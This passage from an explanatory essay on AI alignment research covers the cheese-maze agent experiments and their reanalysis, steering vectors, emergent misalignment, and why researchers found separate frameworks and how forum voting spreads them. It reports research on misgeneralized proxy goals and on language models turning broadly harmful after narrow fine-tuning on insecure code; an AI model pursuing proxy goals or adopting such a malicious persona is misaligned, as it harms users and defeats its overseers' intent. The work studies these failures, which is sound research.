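Each x is a distance, and each b is a coefficient for how much that distance counts. On another 2,000 mazes, the regression correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 83.3% of the time, while always guessing "yes" would have been right 69.1% of the time. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese had a coefficient of −0.623, even though the regression also included the path distance. A one-unit increase in this straight-line distance, on the regression's scale, would lower a 50% chance of reaching the cheese to about 35%.

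This looked like a success for shard theory, but a reader warned that the path distance to the cheese and the straight-line distance were correlated. The correlation was 0.886, which makes it hard to separate their effects with a regression. In April 2023, the team published a more careful analysis of 5,239 mazes with a junction, keeping only factors whose coefficients had the same sign across many versions of the regression. Mini and colleagues later ran the reduced regression on 13 of the 15 networks, including the original one.

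| Distance | First analysis | Reanalysis | Range across 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Junction to cheese, by path | −1.084 | −0.577 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Junction to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 | −0.745 to +0.150 |
| Junction to top-right 5 × 5 region, straight line | +1.326 | dropped | – |

The positive coefficient had puzzled the team because it implied that the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the junction was further from the corner. The reanalysis treated the coefficient as a statistical artifact. The team was confident about the first two factors in the table. It had also tested path distance by editing mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without moving the cheese, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to go for it.

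The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese mattered was weak. The regression was right 82.4% of the time with all three remaining factors and 81.7% without this one. On a fresh batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out made no difference. Turner said he should not have made it a headline result.

Mini and colleagues nevertheless wrote that October that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. They were more cautious in their appendix, where the results for the 13 networks add to the doubt. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. It was most negative in the 5 × 5 network, which the team happened to have picked. The other two factors had negative coefficients in all 13. Each of these regressions used only about 550 mazes, so it could have missed a small effect, but a prediction about what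 training generally produces should hold in more than one favourable case.

One questionnaire respondent had also expected straight-line distance to matter more than path distance, partly because of how convolutional networks process images. This respondent had talked to the team and may have known something about the results. Still, their argument didn't depend on shard theory, so even a strong effect would have had another possible explanation.

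The strongest finding is that the mouse is more likely to fetch cheese near the top-right corner. Shard theorists can explain this easily, since that is where the mouse found cheese in training. But the reanalysis described a simple objective that might produce the same pattern. The agent would get some value on every turn for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for touching the cheese. It would prefer to get both sooner, and it would not know that touching the cheese ends the episode. The team doubted that this objective would fit the data in detail but hadn't tested it.

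Turner had another argument against a single misgeneralized goal. "Go to the top-right region" would not have earned full reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. "Go to the cheese" would have, but the trained mouse often ignores the cheese. This rules out the two simplest goals but not a more complicated one that combines them. One critic also pointed out that someone could model each shard as a small agent with its own utility function.

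### Steering the mouse

With the mouse at the start of a maze, Turner's team then recorded the activations halfway through the network, once with the cheese present and once without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". They subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the junction fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

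Subtracting the vector seems to have hidden the cheese at one location rather than removed the network's desire for it. In some mazes the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there. If the vector had represented desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse keener, but adding it had almost no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

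The team found that 11 of the 128 channels in the same layer track the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6 at the matching point in one of these channels. When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in that channel, to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding place instead.

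To measure how well this worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to the target:

P_path = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

Here π_i is the probability of the correct move at step i. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Places far from the route to the top right were harder to steer towards.

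Readers had given a probability of between 1% and 40% to a related claim, that editing at most 0.01% of activations would easily steer the mouse to a range of places in at least three-quarters of mazes. The edit changed one activation, about 0.003% of the layer, so it was within that limit. But the team reported average path probabilities instead of the share of mazes in which steering worked, so the forecasts are hard to score.

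These results show a good deal about the network, but they don't support shard theory over mesa-optimization. A network that searched for a route to a target would also change course if someone changed its target, which is the idea behind retargeting the search. Finding the cheese's location represented in a form people can recognise might seem to support natural abstractions, but training strongly encouraged the network to represent that location, so most theories would predict this. Simulator theory and infra-Bayesianism have no clear implications for this kind of maze agent.

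The work was influential anyway, because it led Turner to steering vectors for language models. Early in the project, he estimated a 60% chance that such vectors could quickly change a language model's values without further training. He later called the broader conjecture his most successful prediction ever. But the prediction was about a technique, which people who reject shard theory can use just as well.

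Another researcher later tested a more exact version of contextual activation on the same network. In a maze without walls, the cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves only within about four squares, measured diagonally. The researcher expected the network's later layers to lose information about distant cheese, but a simple classifier could detect from almost every layer whether the maze contained cheese. It was still right 90% of the time using the final output that determines the moves. The cheese's influence was therefore local, as shard theory suggests, but not because the network lost the information about distant cheese.

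### Would a stronger agent simply seek cheese?

A reader of the reanalysis thought the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. He predicted that by the time agents reach human-level ability, describing them as plain cheese-seekers will be both simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards.

Turner answered that the network was strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. But he also thought the network was very unlikely to learn an explicit search algorithm, because search is awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. That makes the experiment a poor test of mesa-optimization, because on either theory we would expect to find no search in a network so unlikely to learn it. The Sokoban networks, which repeat their computation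 several times before each move, did learn to plan.

The reader suggested training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. The original network had reached the cheese in 69% of test mazes. He offered an even bet that some version of DreamerV3 would reach it in more than 90%, and gave about a 20% chance of more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a result above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. They had agreed on a system, a measurement and roughly where their expectations differed, but nobody seems to have run the experiment. Turner also thought the result would be weak evidence for or against shard theory as applied to language models.

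The reader also predicted that a small change in training would be enough to produce a pure cheese-seeker. Langosco and colleagues had already run a similar test. As they enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, agents got better at finding it anywhere, though they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The reader guessed that the 15 × 15 network would find the cheese more than 95% of the time. Turner congratulated him and showed him the results, though Turner had also found a few runs in which that network's mouse ignored the cheese. These results don't distinguish between mesa-optimization and shard theory, because both imply that varied training weakens proxies that often fail.

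Meanwhile, people looking for mesa-optimizers were using a different testbed. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* describes training small models similar to GPT-2 to find the shortest paths through mazes, in order to learn what search looks like inside a network. These models are a more promising place to look for search than the cheese network. But the two projects used different types of network and addressed different questions, so a result from one can't easily count against the other.

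Studying a single network is also risky. In another maze by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* investigated this apparent general preference for colour over shape by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents had learned to detect their target through an arbitrary colour channel of the image, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change their preference.

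A theory of what training produces should therefore predict how often each result occurs over many training runs. Brown and Young's 2026 experiment, with its 108 agents, is much better suited to testing such predictions. It may even be possible to test Turner's prediction about distance with their data. If they kept the layouts of the individual mazes, someone could check whether an agent's choice depended on which object was nearer, measuring distance first along the path and then in a straight line.

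### Emergent misalignment as a test

A maze agent doesn't predict text, so testing simulator theory requires a language model. Emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads after narrow fine-tuning, involves more of the frameworks. Betley and colleagues found it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, and they registered 48 of their test questions in advance.

Registering the questions kept the researchers from choosing only those that produced alarming answers, but it didn't commit any framework to a result. The experts whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before releasing their results did not foresee the effect, and no framework's followers had published a forecast of it. Simulator theorists have the best explanation, but they gave it when they already knew the result, which makes it worth less than a forecast.

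Later studies looked for the cause inside the models. Persona features are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a type of character, much as the maze network's channels correspond to the location of the cheese. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that bad training data draws on directions that were present before fine-tuning. Simulator theorists would expect this, but so would believers in natural abstractions and shard theorists, who think that training strengthens existing computations. The finding is mainly evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates malice from nothing, which none of these frameworks implies.

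Vetter and colleagues came closer to a test that could tell the frameworks apart when they compared question-and-answer pairs with human-written texts about villains, but they did not establish whether the Assistant's voice or the model-generated phrasing made the difference. To separate the two, researchers could use the same model-written sentences in both conditions, once as the Assistant's replies and once as the words of a character in a story. If the story damaged the Assistant's behaviour just as much, that would count against simulator theory's explanation.

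A further experiment could involve three frameworks. Researchers would train the Assistant to give harmful advice, then test the model by asking the Assistant about unrelated matters and by having the model write a story in which an honest doctor answers requests for advice.

| Framework | Assistant on unrelated matters | Honest doctor in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator theory | Harmful, if training selected a malicious character | Good advice |
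| Shard theory | Mostly harmless, if requests for advice activate the habit | Harmful advice |
| Mesa-optimization | Harmful where this serves the learned objective | Harmful where this serves the learned objective |

These readings of the theories are plausible, but followers of the theories might reject them. A shard theorist could say that the Assistant's voice helps activate the habit, and would then make the same prediction about the doctor as a simulator theorist. Followers of mesa-optimization would have to say which objective they expected, since otherwise almost any pattern would fit their theory. The experiment would be useful only if people settled these points before seeing the results.

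### What a fair test needs

Both sides first have to agree on a system that could show what each of them expects. The maze network was a good place to look for several context-dependent goals but a bad place to look for search. One of the Sokoban networks would be fairer, because there is already strong evidence that it plans. Researchers could then test whether its planning serves the same preferences in every type of puzzle or preferences that vary with context. No single system is likely to test all five frameworks, though, because infra-Bayesianism concerns ideal agents and natural abstractions mainly concerns concepts rather than goals.

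People also need to publish their predictions before anyone sees the results, along with probabilities and a scoring rule. Turner's questionnaire did much of this, which is still unusual among the frameworks. However, the answers to some of its central questions depended on how his own team would describe the network. It would be better to ask about a measurement, such as the share of mazes in which the mouse reaches the cheese, and to have someone with no stake in either theory do the scoring.

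Finally, the frameworks must assign clearly different probabilities to the result. One reader, for example, gave a 70% chance that straight-line distance would matter after accounting for the other distances. Suppose a committed shard theorist had said 90%, and an observer thought each of them equally likely to be right. If the effect turned up, the observer's confidence in the shard theorist would rise only to

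0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

If the effect didn't turn up, the observer's confidence in shard theory would fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. With these numbers, the experiment could lower that confidence much more than it could raise it. If the other forecast had been 10% instead of 70%, finding the effect would have raised the observer's confidence to 90%.

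## Why do researchers start new frameworks instead of joining old ones?

In 2023, Soares argued that the most capable alignment researchers rarely work on the same question. In his word, they don't "stack". If they did, a team with four times as many of them would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he thought, each skilled newcomer with a strong vision started a new line of research. By his account, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes didn't help each other, Wentworth's arrival hadn't sped up either of them, and Kosoy's work overlapped with nobody else's.

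Soares tried a few ways of getting several capable leaders to work in the same direction, but none succeeded. He still thought it was healthy for researchers to work separately, because many sciences began with individuals exploring alone and later generations following whoever found something. But he worried that, as a result, adding more researchers might do little to bring a solution closer.

His claim is partly true by definition. He was talking about people who push in a new direction rather than just add to existing work, which excludes anyone who joined an older framework. He also allowed for exceptions, such as Diffractor's work with Kosoy. Pope and Turner developed shard theory together, and mesa-optimization had five authors. So researchers do collaborate on frameworks, but usually in very small groups.

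### How much do extra paths help?

Soares illustrated his worry with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every visionary's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. Adding more visionaries would not bring the first success any sooner, because it would still come 30 years after the first visionary started.

One reader replied that research times are uncertain and proposed an exponential distribution. If each path takes 30 years on average, the chance that it is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). For five independent paths, the chance that all are unfinished is

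(e^(−t/30))^5 = e^(−t/6)

The first success therefore comes after 6 years on average, the same as if the five researchers had combined their efforts on one project without any loss. But the exponential distribution has the odd property that a path someone has worked on for 25 years is no closer to success than one just started.

Another reader pointed out that Soares's worry applies again if every path needs some minimum time. Suppose each path takes 20 years plus an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 years. One path still takes 30 years on average. With five paths, the first success comes after 20 + 10/5 = 22 years on average, but no number of paths could bring it below 20.

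Soares guessed that assistants and administrative support could make one visionary about twice as fast. The table compares that with starting four more paths.

| Time each path needs | One path | Five paths | One path at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Exponential, mean 30 | 30 | 6 | 15 |
| 20 years plus exponential, mean 10 | 30 | 22 | 15 |

Helping someone else is the better choice if research takes a long minimum time that can't be avoided, while starting a new path is better if success can come at any time. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argued that observing the behaviour of existing systems is easy to divide among many people. Theoretical work is harder to divide because, in the worst case, it needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory. The minimum-time model is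 therefore the most plausible of the three for natural abstractions or infra-Bayesianism. The minimum may be shorter for latecomers, though, because they can read about what others tried.

All three models assume that every path eventually succeeds. Another reader thought that most paths fail, and that nobody can tell which until someone checks. If each has an independent 10% chance of working, five paths give a 41% chance that at least one works, and twenty give 88%. On this view, new frameworks are valuable even if they save no time, but less so if they share a weakness. For example, several plans could fail together if people cannot read a network's concepts.

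Soares also set a high standard. One commenter objected that large projects almost never finish four times faster with four times the staff. It is therefore normal for people's work not to stack perfectly, and only a project that gained little from extra people would need a special explanation.

### Are new directions easy to find?

Soares's explanation was that there are an enormous number of possible approaches and that few people have an intuition strong enough to guide their choice. Those few have different intuitions, so they choose different approaches.

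Adam Shimi's experience suggests that new directions are hard to produce on demand. In 2022, he ran an incubator called Refine at Conjecture, an AI company in London. Refine paid people for three months to develop their own alignment ideas, and Shimi hoped to produce more researchers like Wentworth, Kosoy and Hubinger, each with a radically different agenda. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scored the result zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't very different from established ones. One was still working out an idea, one had found a field-building project, and one wanted to learn more before starting.

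Shimi partly blamed his recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so he attracted people with similar backgrounds and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also came to doubt the goal, since training people to find new directions leaves the next generation with the hard question of what alignment needs.

Five people are a small sample, but the result is evidence against the idea that newcomers will start new frameworks if given the freedom. It fits Soares's view that useful intuitions are rare. It doesn't show whether people with such intuitions pursue separate approaches because there are many to explore or because nobody has a place for them.

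### Is there room to join?

Someone who wants to join a framework may find only one or two people to work with. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole agenda has between 1 and 10 full-time staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical field at about 600 people, of whom two are at CORAL, where Kosoy works. It lists 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its figures are intuitive guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference in scale is large.

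Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, or improving models by repeatedly adjusting their behaviour. That figure includes teams at AI companies that refine models after their initial training, and each entry in the review received only about two hours of work.

Small groups also tend to have one leader. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, interviewed 31 people in the field in early 2024 and published the results on the EA Forum. It called people who link theory to experiments through original ideas "Connectors", and named Hubinger and Turner as examples. Most small organisations existed to pursue one Connector's vision, so they wanted people to run experiments and had little need for a second Connector. Several interviewees at growing organisations thought that people with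 strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. If so, a person able to found a framework will often be a poor fit for someone else's, regardless of how wide the range of possible ideas is.

Supervision is scarce too. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 managers, research leads and funders, and reported on the EA Forum that organisations had too few senior people to train newcomers, so they hired people who could already work alone. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. That could make stacking even rarer, because a founder with capable AI assistants has less need to recruit people.

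It is hard to tell whether a group attracts no one because it is small or stays small because its ideas persuade no one. One reader of Soares's argument found the second explanation somewhat convincing in cases where someone had tried for years to win others over. Funding also matters. CORAL asked for money to hire a third researcher and raised none.

### Grants for individuals

Between 2019 and 2022, when the five frameworks appeared, a person with an unusual idea could get paid to work on it alone. Wentworth left a job in data science in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later. In 2021, he recommended independent research to others in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and he spent about a day on each application to the Long-Term Future Fund, the grantmaker he thought most suitable.

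The fund did want applicants to have a strategy. Wentworth advised them to work out which problems in alignment were most important and how they would solve them, and he guessed that most people who could answer clearly got funded. A newcomer without references could qualify by publishing a research strategy online and explaining the intuitions behind it. This was a good way to find independent thinkers, but it also gave newcomers a reason to have a distinctive view of the whole problem. A plan to help Kosoy prove a lemma would have been harder to present as a strategy for solving alignment.

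By 2024, funders of independent researchers were telling MATS that they wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions rather than many speculative new agendas. If grants had been the main reason researchers started new frameworks, fewer should have appeared after that change, but nobody has counted them. Grants for individuals also can't explain all five frameworks, since Turner was a postdoc at a university centre when he worked on shard theory.

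### Does owning a framework bring credit?

A researcher is more likely to become known for founding a framework than for fixing a gap in somebody else's. The evidence that this motivates people is mostly opinion. One reader of Soares's argument said that alignment researchers prefer to reinvent things because it is more fun and earns more karma, whereas academics must build on earlier work to get published. But psychologists also tend to avoid other people's theories, even though they publish in journals, so academic publishing may not be enough to prevent this.

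The 2024 MATS interviews give some indirect support. People in the field seemed to regard a complete model of how AI could lead to disaster as high-status, even though such models are very hard to get right. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS complained that researchers and prolific writers get more status than people who start organisations. But a prolific writer can gain status by explaining or extending someone else's framework, so his complaint is little evidence that status comes from owning one.

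The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar held in 2026 for people looking for new ways to frame the alignment problem, describe the opposite incentive. They argue that funders and peers reward work whose value others can easily see, and that most training programmes want results within months, which people can reliably produce only by working inside an existing frame. Their thirty participants apparently found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output. The organisers have an interest in this account because it justifies their seminar, but it fits what funders told MATS.

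The incentives to join a framework and to start one may affect different people. A beginner who needs a job has good reason to work on an established problem, while someone with a reputation may gain more from a theory of their own. To test whether researchers start frameworks to get credit for owning them, someone could compare founders' grants, jobs and citations with those of the people who make the second or third major contribution. If the later contributors do as well, credit for ownership can't explain much.

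### What is hard to pass on

Some of what a founder knows may not be in the published work. Soon after "Risks from Learned Optimization" appeared, people on a forum discussed why different groups had written so little in defence of their priorities. One compared a researcher's intuition to the part of the game-playing program AlphaZero that proposes promising moves, which gives useful answers without showing the reasons for them. A newcomer who can't get the reasons from the text has to learn them by spending a long time with the founder, and may find it easier to follow their own intuitions.

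Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that the Alignment Forum offered little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. The best feedback came from talking with other researchers, but beginners usually didn't know any.

Even long conversations don't always lead researchers to join forces. A participant in the forum discussion estimated that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, and perhaps more than 100, arguing about their agendas. He thought each side could state the other's position reasonably well on many points. They still didn't join forces, so a failure to understand each other can't have been the only obstacle. Secrecy was another obstacle. A researcher described a conversation with someone from a different organisation in which neither could reveal some of what they had learned at work, and they felt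 like two people on ice who had pushed away from each other and could no longer change course.

### Reinvention

If researchers start afresh too often, we would expect them to sometimes rediscover what others already know. The reader who blamed fun and karma gave simulator theory as an example. He thought the field could have understood predictive systems several years earlier if people had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

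Friston's theory of active inference treats perception and action as two ways to make predictions fit the world. A person who expects to feel warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. A base model in training can only revise its predictions. Active inference might therefore help answer the question janus left open about the effect of reinforcement learning.

Some people did eventually connect active inference with janus's essay "Simulators". Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, said in the AXRP episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that he had co-written a paper on language models as "atypical active inference agents", partly in response to the essay. The paper came out in December 2023, more than a year after "Simulators". It shows that the two theories were related, but not that an earlier start would have saved several years. To support that claim,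 someone would have to name a result that alignment researchers struggled to reach and that Friston's followers already had.

Mesa-optimization is a weaker example of reinvention. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that many of the proposed remedies resembled earlier ones for "daemons" or "misaligned subagents". But Hubinger and colleagues had set out to replace the older vocabulary, and the same participant thought they had described the problem more clearly and made a stronger case that it would arise by default.

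He drew a more optimistic conclusion from such overlaps. Groups with very different agendas kept encountering the same difficulties, such as how an AI could teach its operator something without manipulating the operator's values. So he thought it was better to run several efforts in parallel than to spend a lot of time deciding which was best. He didn't discuss the risk that two groups working on the same difficulty under different names will miss each other's solutions.

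### Where researchers do build on each other's work

Stacking does happen in some parts of alignment. One of Soares's readers gave two examples, interpretability and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check). Several groups worked on each, and both areas had grown considerably in the previous couple of years.

Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Arb Research listed five papers on debate from several teams in 2025, including a new protocol, an experiment on controversial claims and a sketch of how to use debate to argue that a system is safe. Each team could start with an existing method.

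Interpretability researchers also share tools and results. Anthropic released its software for tracing computations through a model, so other groups could use it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activations into separate features, and made that research a lower priority. Anyone using sparse autoencoders could learn from this, whatever they believed about mesa-optimizers or shards. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists people from rival companies under one agenda, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Sam Marks of Anthropic.

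These examples show that alignment researchers are willing to join others' work when they can use the same tools on the same models and soon see whether something works. Hubinger and Turner's joint paper on steering vectors fits this pattern. Soares could accept all of this, since he thought the work of observing existing systems was easy to divide among researchers, and he valued these areas less than his critic did. The examples leave open whether theorists could combine their efforts in the same way.

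### Explaining a frame or solving a problem

Wentworth and Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, have given conflicting advice on how a framework can win people over. In his guide for independent researchers, Wentworth warned that they would spend a lot of effort explaining their ways of thinking about the problem, which he called frames. He quoted Kuhn's remark that each writer on optics before Newton had to build the field again from its foundations. Wentworth thought these explanations helped the field towards a paradigm, and that researchers also needed them to get funding and useful criticism.

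Kwa thought this misread Kuhn. He argued that a paradigm wins by solving problems that supporters of rival paradigms also consider important, not by people explaining their frames to one another until they settle on an average. He advised researchers to find out which problems matter to people as different as Soares, Christiano and David Bau, who leads an interpretability group, and then to apply their own concepts to those problems. He accepted that a framework needs some development before it can solve anything.

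Franklin's success with the Leyden jar supports Kwa, since Franklin's rivals also wanted to understand the jar. But Wentworth called explanation a necessary step towards a paradigm, and Kwa's point is that it isn't sufficient, so both can be right. They disagree mainly about how researchers should divide their time.

Kwa's advice depends on rivals recognising some of the same problems, and they do. For example, interpretability researchers of every kind would like to know whether a set of activations represents trees or the sky between branches. If Wentworth's mathematics of natural latents could settle such cases when existing tools couldn't, these researchers would have a reason to use it even if they had never read his account of why abstractions are natural.

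## How does publishing on forums affect which frameworks spread?

Kwa's advice works only if people from rival schools notice what a framework has solved. All five frameworks had many of their early readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These forums differ from journals in who can publish, what readers see first and when anyone checks the work.

### Who can post, and what do readers see?

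Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and write about almost anything, though moderators check new users' first contributions and reject some. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members can post there without review, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become one. Members can also promote LessWrong posts to the Forum. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts, which moderators aim to accept or reject within three days. Each submission appears on LessWrong immediately and stays there even if they reject it. A journal, by contrast, publishes a paper only after reviewers and editors have accepted it.

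Readers then vote on posts. LessWrong asks them to upvote what they want to see more of, which may not be what they think is true. Votes from users with more karma also count for more. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength*, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a new user and 2 points from someone with 1,000 karma. Users can also cast strong votes. On the EA Forum, which runs on the same software, these are worth 1 point from a new user, 10 points at 25,000 karma and 16 at 500,000, according to the EA Forum's *Vote strength*. Journal editors also trust some referees more than others, but they choose people who know the subject, whereas forum users vote on whatever they happen to read.

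The home page favours recent posts with high scores, so a few strong votes in the first hours can bring in many more readers. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to feature and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. More than half usually open the email, so it can put a new alignment paper in front of more people at once than most journals could.

Neither site's published rules require authors to compare their ideas with earlier work. To reach LessWrong's front page, a post should be relevant, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. Conference reviewers usually ask how a paper differs from previous research, so papers normally include a section on this. The forum's nearest equivalent to a citation is a pingback, a link from one post to another. Pingback counts, like citation counts, give a passing mention the same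 weight as a detailed comparison. LessWrong still had no feature for sorting posts by pingbacks when Raemon, of the LessWrong team, published *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* in December 2023. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" ranked first for 2022, with 158 pingbacks.

### Reviewing posts a year later

Every winter, users look back at posts that are between one and two years old. LessWrong compares this annual review to peer review. For two weeks users nominate posts, for about a month they write reviews, and for another two weeks they vote. Each voter has 500 points to spend. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45, which fits the formula

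cost = n(n + 1)/2

A voter can therefore give the strongest vote to 11 posts, or a vote of strength 4 to 50 posts. Strongly backing a few favourites leaves less voting power for other posts.

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users nominated 579 of that year's 5,330 forum posts and reviewed 168, which went to the final vote. Those 168 posts received 227 reviews in all, or about 1.4 each. By comparison, ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on alignment, averaged about 2.5 reviews per paper.

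The frameworks have done well in these votes. *Risks from Learned Optimization* came second among experienced users in the *2019 Review*. In the 2022 review, Turner's essay on reward came 5th, "Simulators" 15th and "The shard theory of human values" 49th, while Soares's critique of shard theory came 117th. Other critical essays ranked highly, with Christiano's response to Yudkowsky 3rd and Soares's essay on the "hard bits" 14th. LawrenceC's nine theses on shard theory scored a fairly high 150 karma, but nobody reviewed them, so they never reached the final vote.

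Some users doubt that the process catches mistakes. In the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, which opened the review in December 2025, one reader objected that the review makes no attempt to falsify posts. He suggested a second review to find posts that readers loved but that turned out to be false or confused. Another reader pointed out that the process can discourage criticism, because a critic who reviews a bad post that nobody else has reviewed gives it the one review it needs to reach the final vote.

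A moderator replied that users could already find overrated posts by comparing each post's original score with its result in the review. If a critical review earns at least 10 karma, LessWrong also displays it whenever it features the post, something journals rarely do for critics. For example, Wentworth's objections to AI control, an approach to using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, appear beside a popular post on the subject.

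The review has also given founders a reason to read outside their own frameworks. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* singles out Kosoy from 94 reviewers for her contribution and notes that she tends to choose different kinds of posts from the others. She made her comments on learning theory and natural abstractions in a review of the 2023 critique.

### How shard theory spread

Shard theory is an example of how a framework spreads on LessWrong. In July 2022, Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*. David Udell posted an overview in August, before Pope and Turner published their main essay on human values. Turner and others then collected the posts into a sequence, which newcomers could read in order. By January 2023, critics and sympathisers had split the theory into theses and "atomic claims", translated it into machine-learning terms and proposed game-theoretic models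 of it. At least a dozen people outside the original group have used "shard" in a title.

LessWrong's tag page *Shard Theory* listed 54 posts in March 2026. The table gives the scores of some of them.

| Post | Type | Date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's essay on reward | Founding essay | July 2022 | 385 | 128 |
| Udell's overview | Restatement | August 2022 | 167 | 34 |
| Pope and Turner on human values | Founding essay | September 2022 | 261 | 67 |
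| Soares on diamonds | Critique | October 2022 | 106 | 19 |
| Geoffrey Miller on heritability | Critique | October 2022 | 82 | 63 |
| LawrenceC's nine theses | Restatement and critique | December 2022 | 150 | 30 |
| Maze study | Result | March 2023 | 334 | 28 |
| Maze reanalysis | Correction | April 2023 | 46 | 11 |

The founding essays and the maze study got much more karma than the critiques and restatements. An April Fools' post in which Turner announced "definitive confirmation" of shard theory got 170, more than any critique or summary on the page. The correction to the maze study did especially badly, with about a seventh of the original's karma. It described the evidence for one of the study's headline claims as weak, and someone who read only the original could easily have missed this.

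However, the difference is mostly among the highest-scoring posts. The eleven posts with titles that describe them as summaries or criticisms of shard theory had a median score of 72, compared with 62 for the nine serious posts that Turner wrote alone. So a typical critique did about as well as a typical post by the theory's best-known author, but no critique became a hit. Miller's critique also drew almost as many comments as Pope and Turner's main essay, so its modest score doesn't mean readers ignored it.

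These figures can't show how much readers value criticism itself. Turner was already well known on the site, and some of his critics were less so. A founding essay may deserve more votes because it contains a new idea, and an experiment may interest people who don't care about the theory. The highest score on the page, 441, went to a post on steering GPT-2-XL, which readers could find useful whether or not they accepted shard theory. Votes are also weighted, so a score doesn't show how many people voted. *Revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum post, raises the concern that scores inflate over the years as users gain stronger votes. Inflation should have less effect on the posts in the table, which appeared within ten months of one another.

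Tagging is also unsystematic. The page includes an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, 15 years before shard theory existed, and a call for mentorship applications. It may also leave out critiques that nobody tagged.

The titles suggest that the posts rarely compare shard theory with other frameworks. Two mention inner alignment and one mentions natural abstractions, but none mentions simulators or infra-Bayesianism. A post can discuss a rival framework without naming it in the title, but a newcomer who used the page as a reading list would find plenty of argument about shard theory and little help in comparing it with the alternatives.

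Newcomers take such lists seriously. The Alignment Forum's guide recommended four introductory sequences, none on any of the five frameworks. A reader who arrived in late 2021 started with "Embedded Agency" because it was at the top of the list, and found it a confusing introduction. Other commenters agreed that the list was out of date, and one noted that it had nothing on interpretability.

### Who stays away?

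In an early discussion of what discouraged people from taking part, a researcher who focused on machine learning said that most of the audience didn't share his assumptions. In his view, they concentrated on extremely superintelligent systems and utility functions, and wanted exact solutions where he wanted methods that could tolerate errors. He saw this in the votes, posts and replies. He thought the previous 20 or so Alignment Forum posts all came from this viewpoint, apart from newsletters and a retrospective. He had written the first two chapters of a sequence to help that audience understand his position, but the third, which set out the position, got fewer votes.

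He didn't think recruiting more people like himself would necessarily help, because he already found it hard to have productive discussions across the divide. He also felt obliged to answer critical comments even when he expected to learn nothing from them. During one dispute, he and Turner switched to private messages and reached a shared understanding about five times faster, by his estimate, because they could skip justifications and explain only the points where they disagreed. He later posted a summary, but many such conversations presumably leave no public trace. The published record may therefore make researchers seem more isolated than they are.

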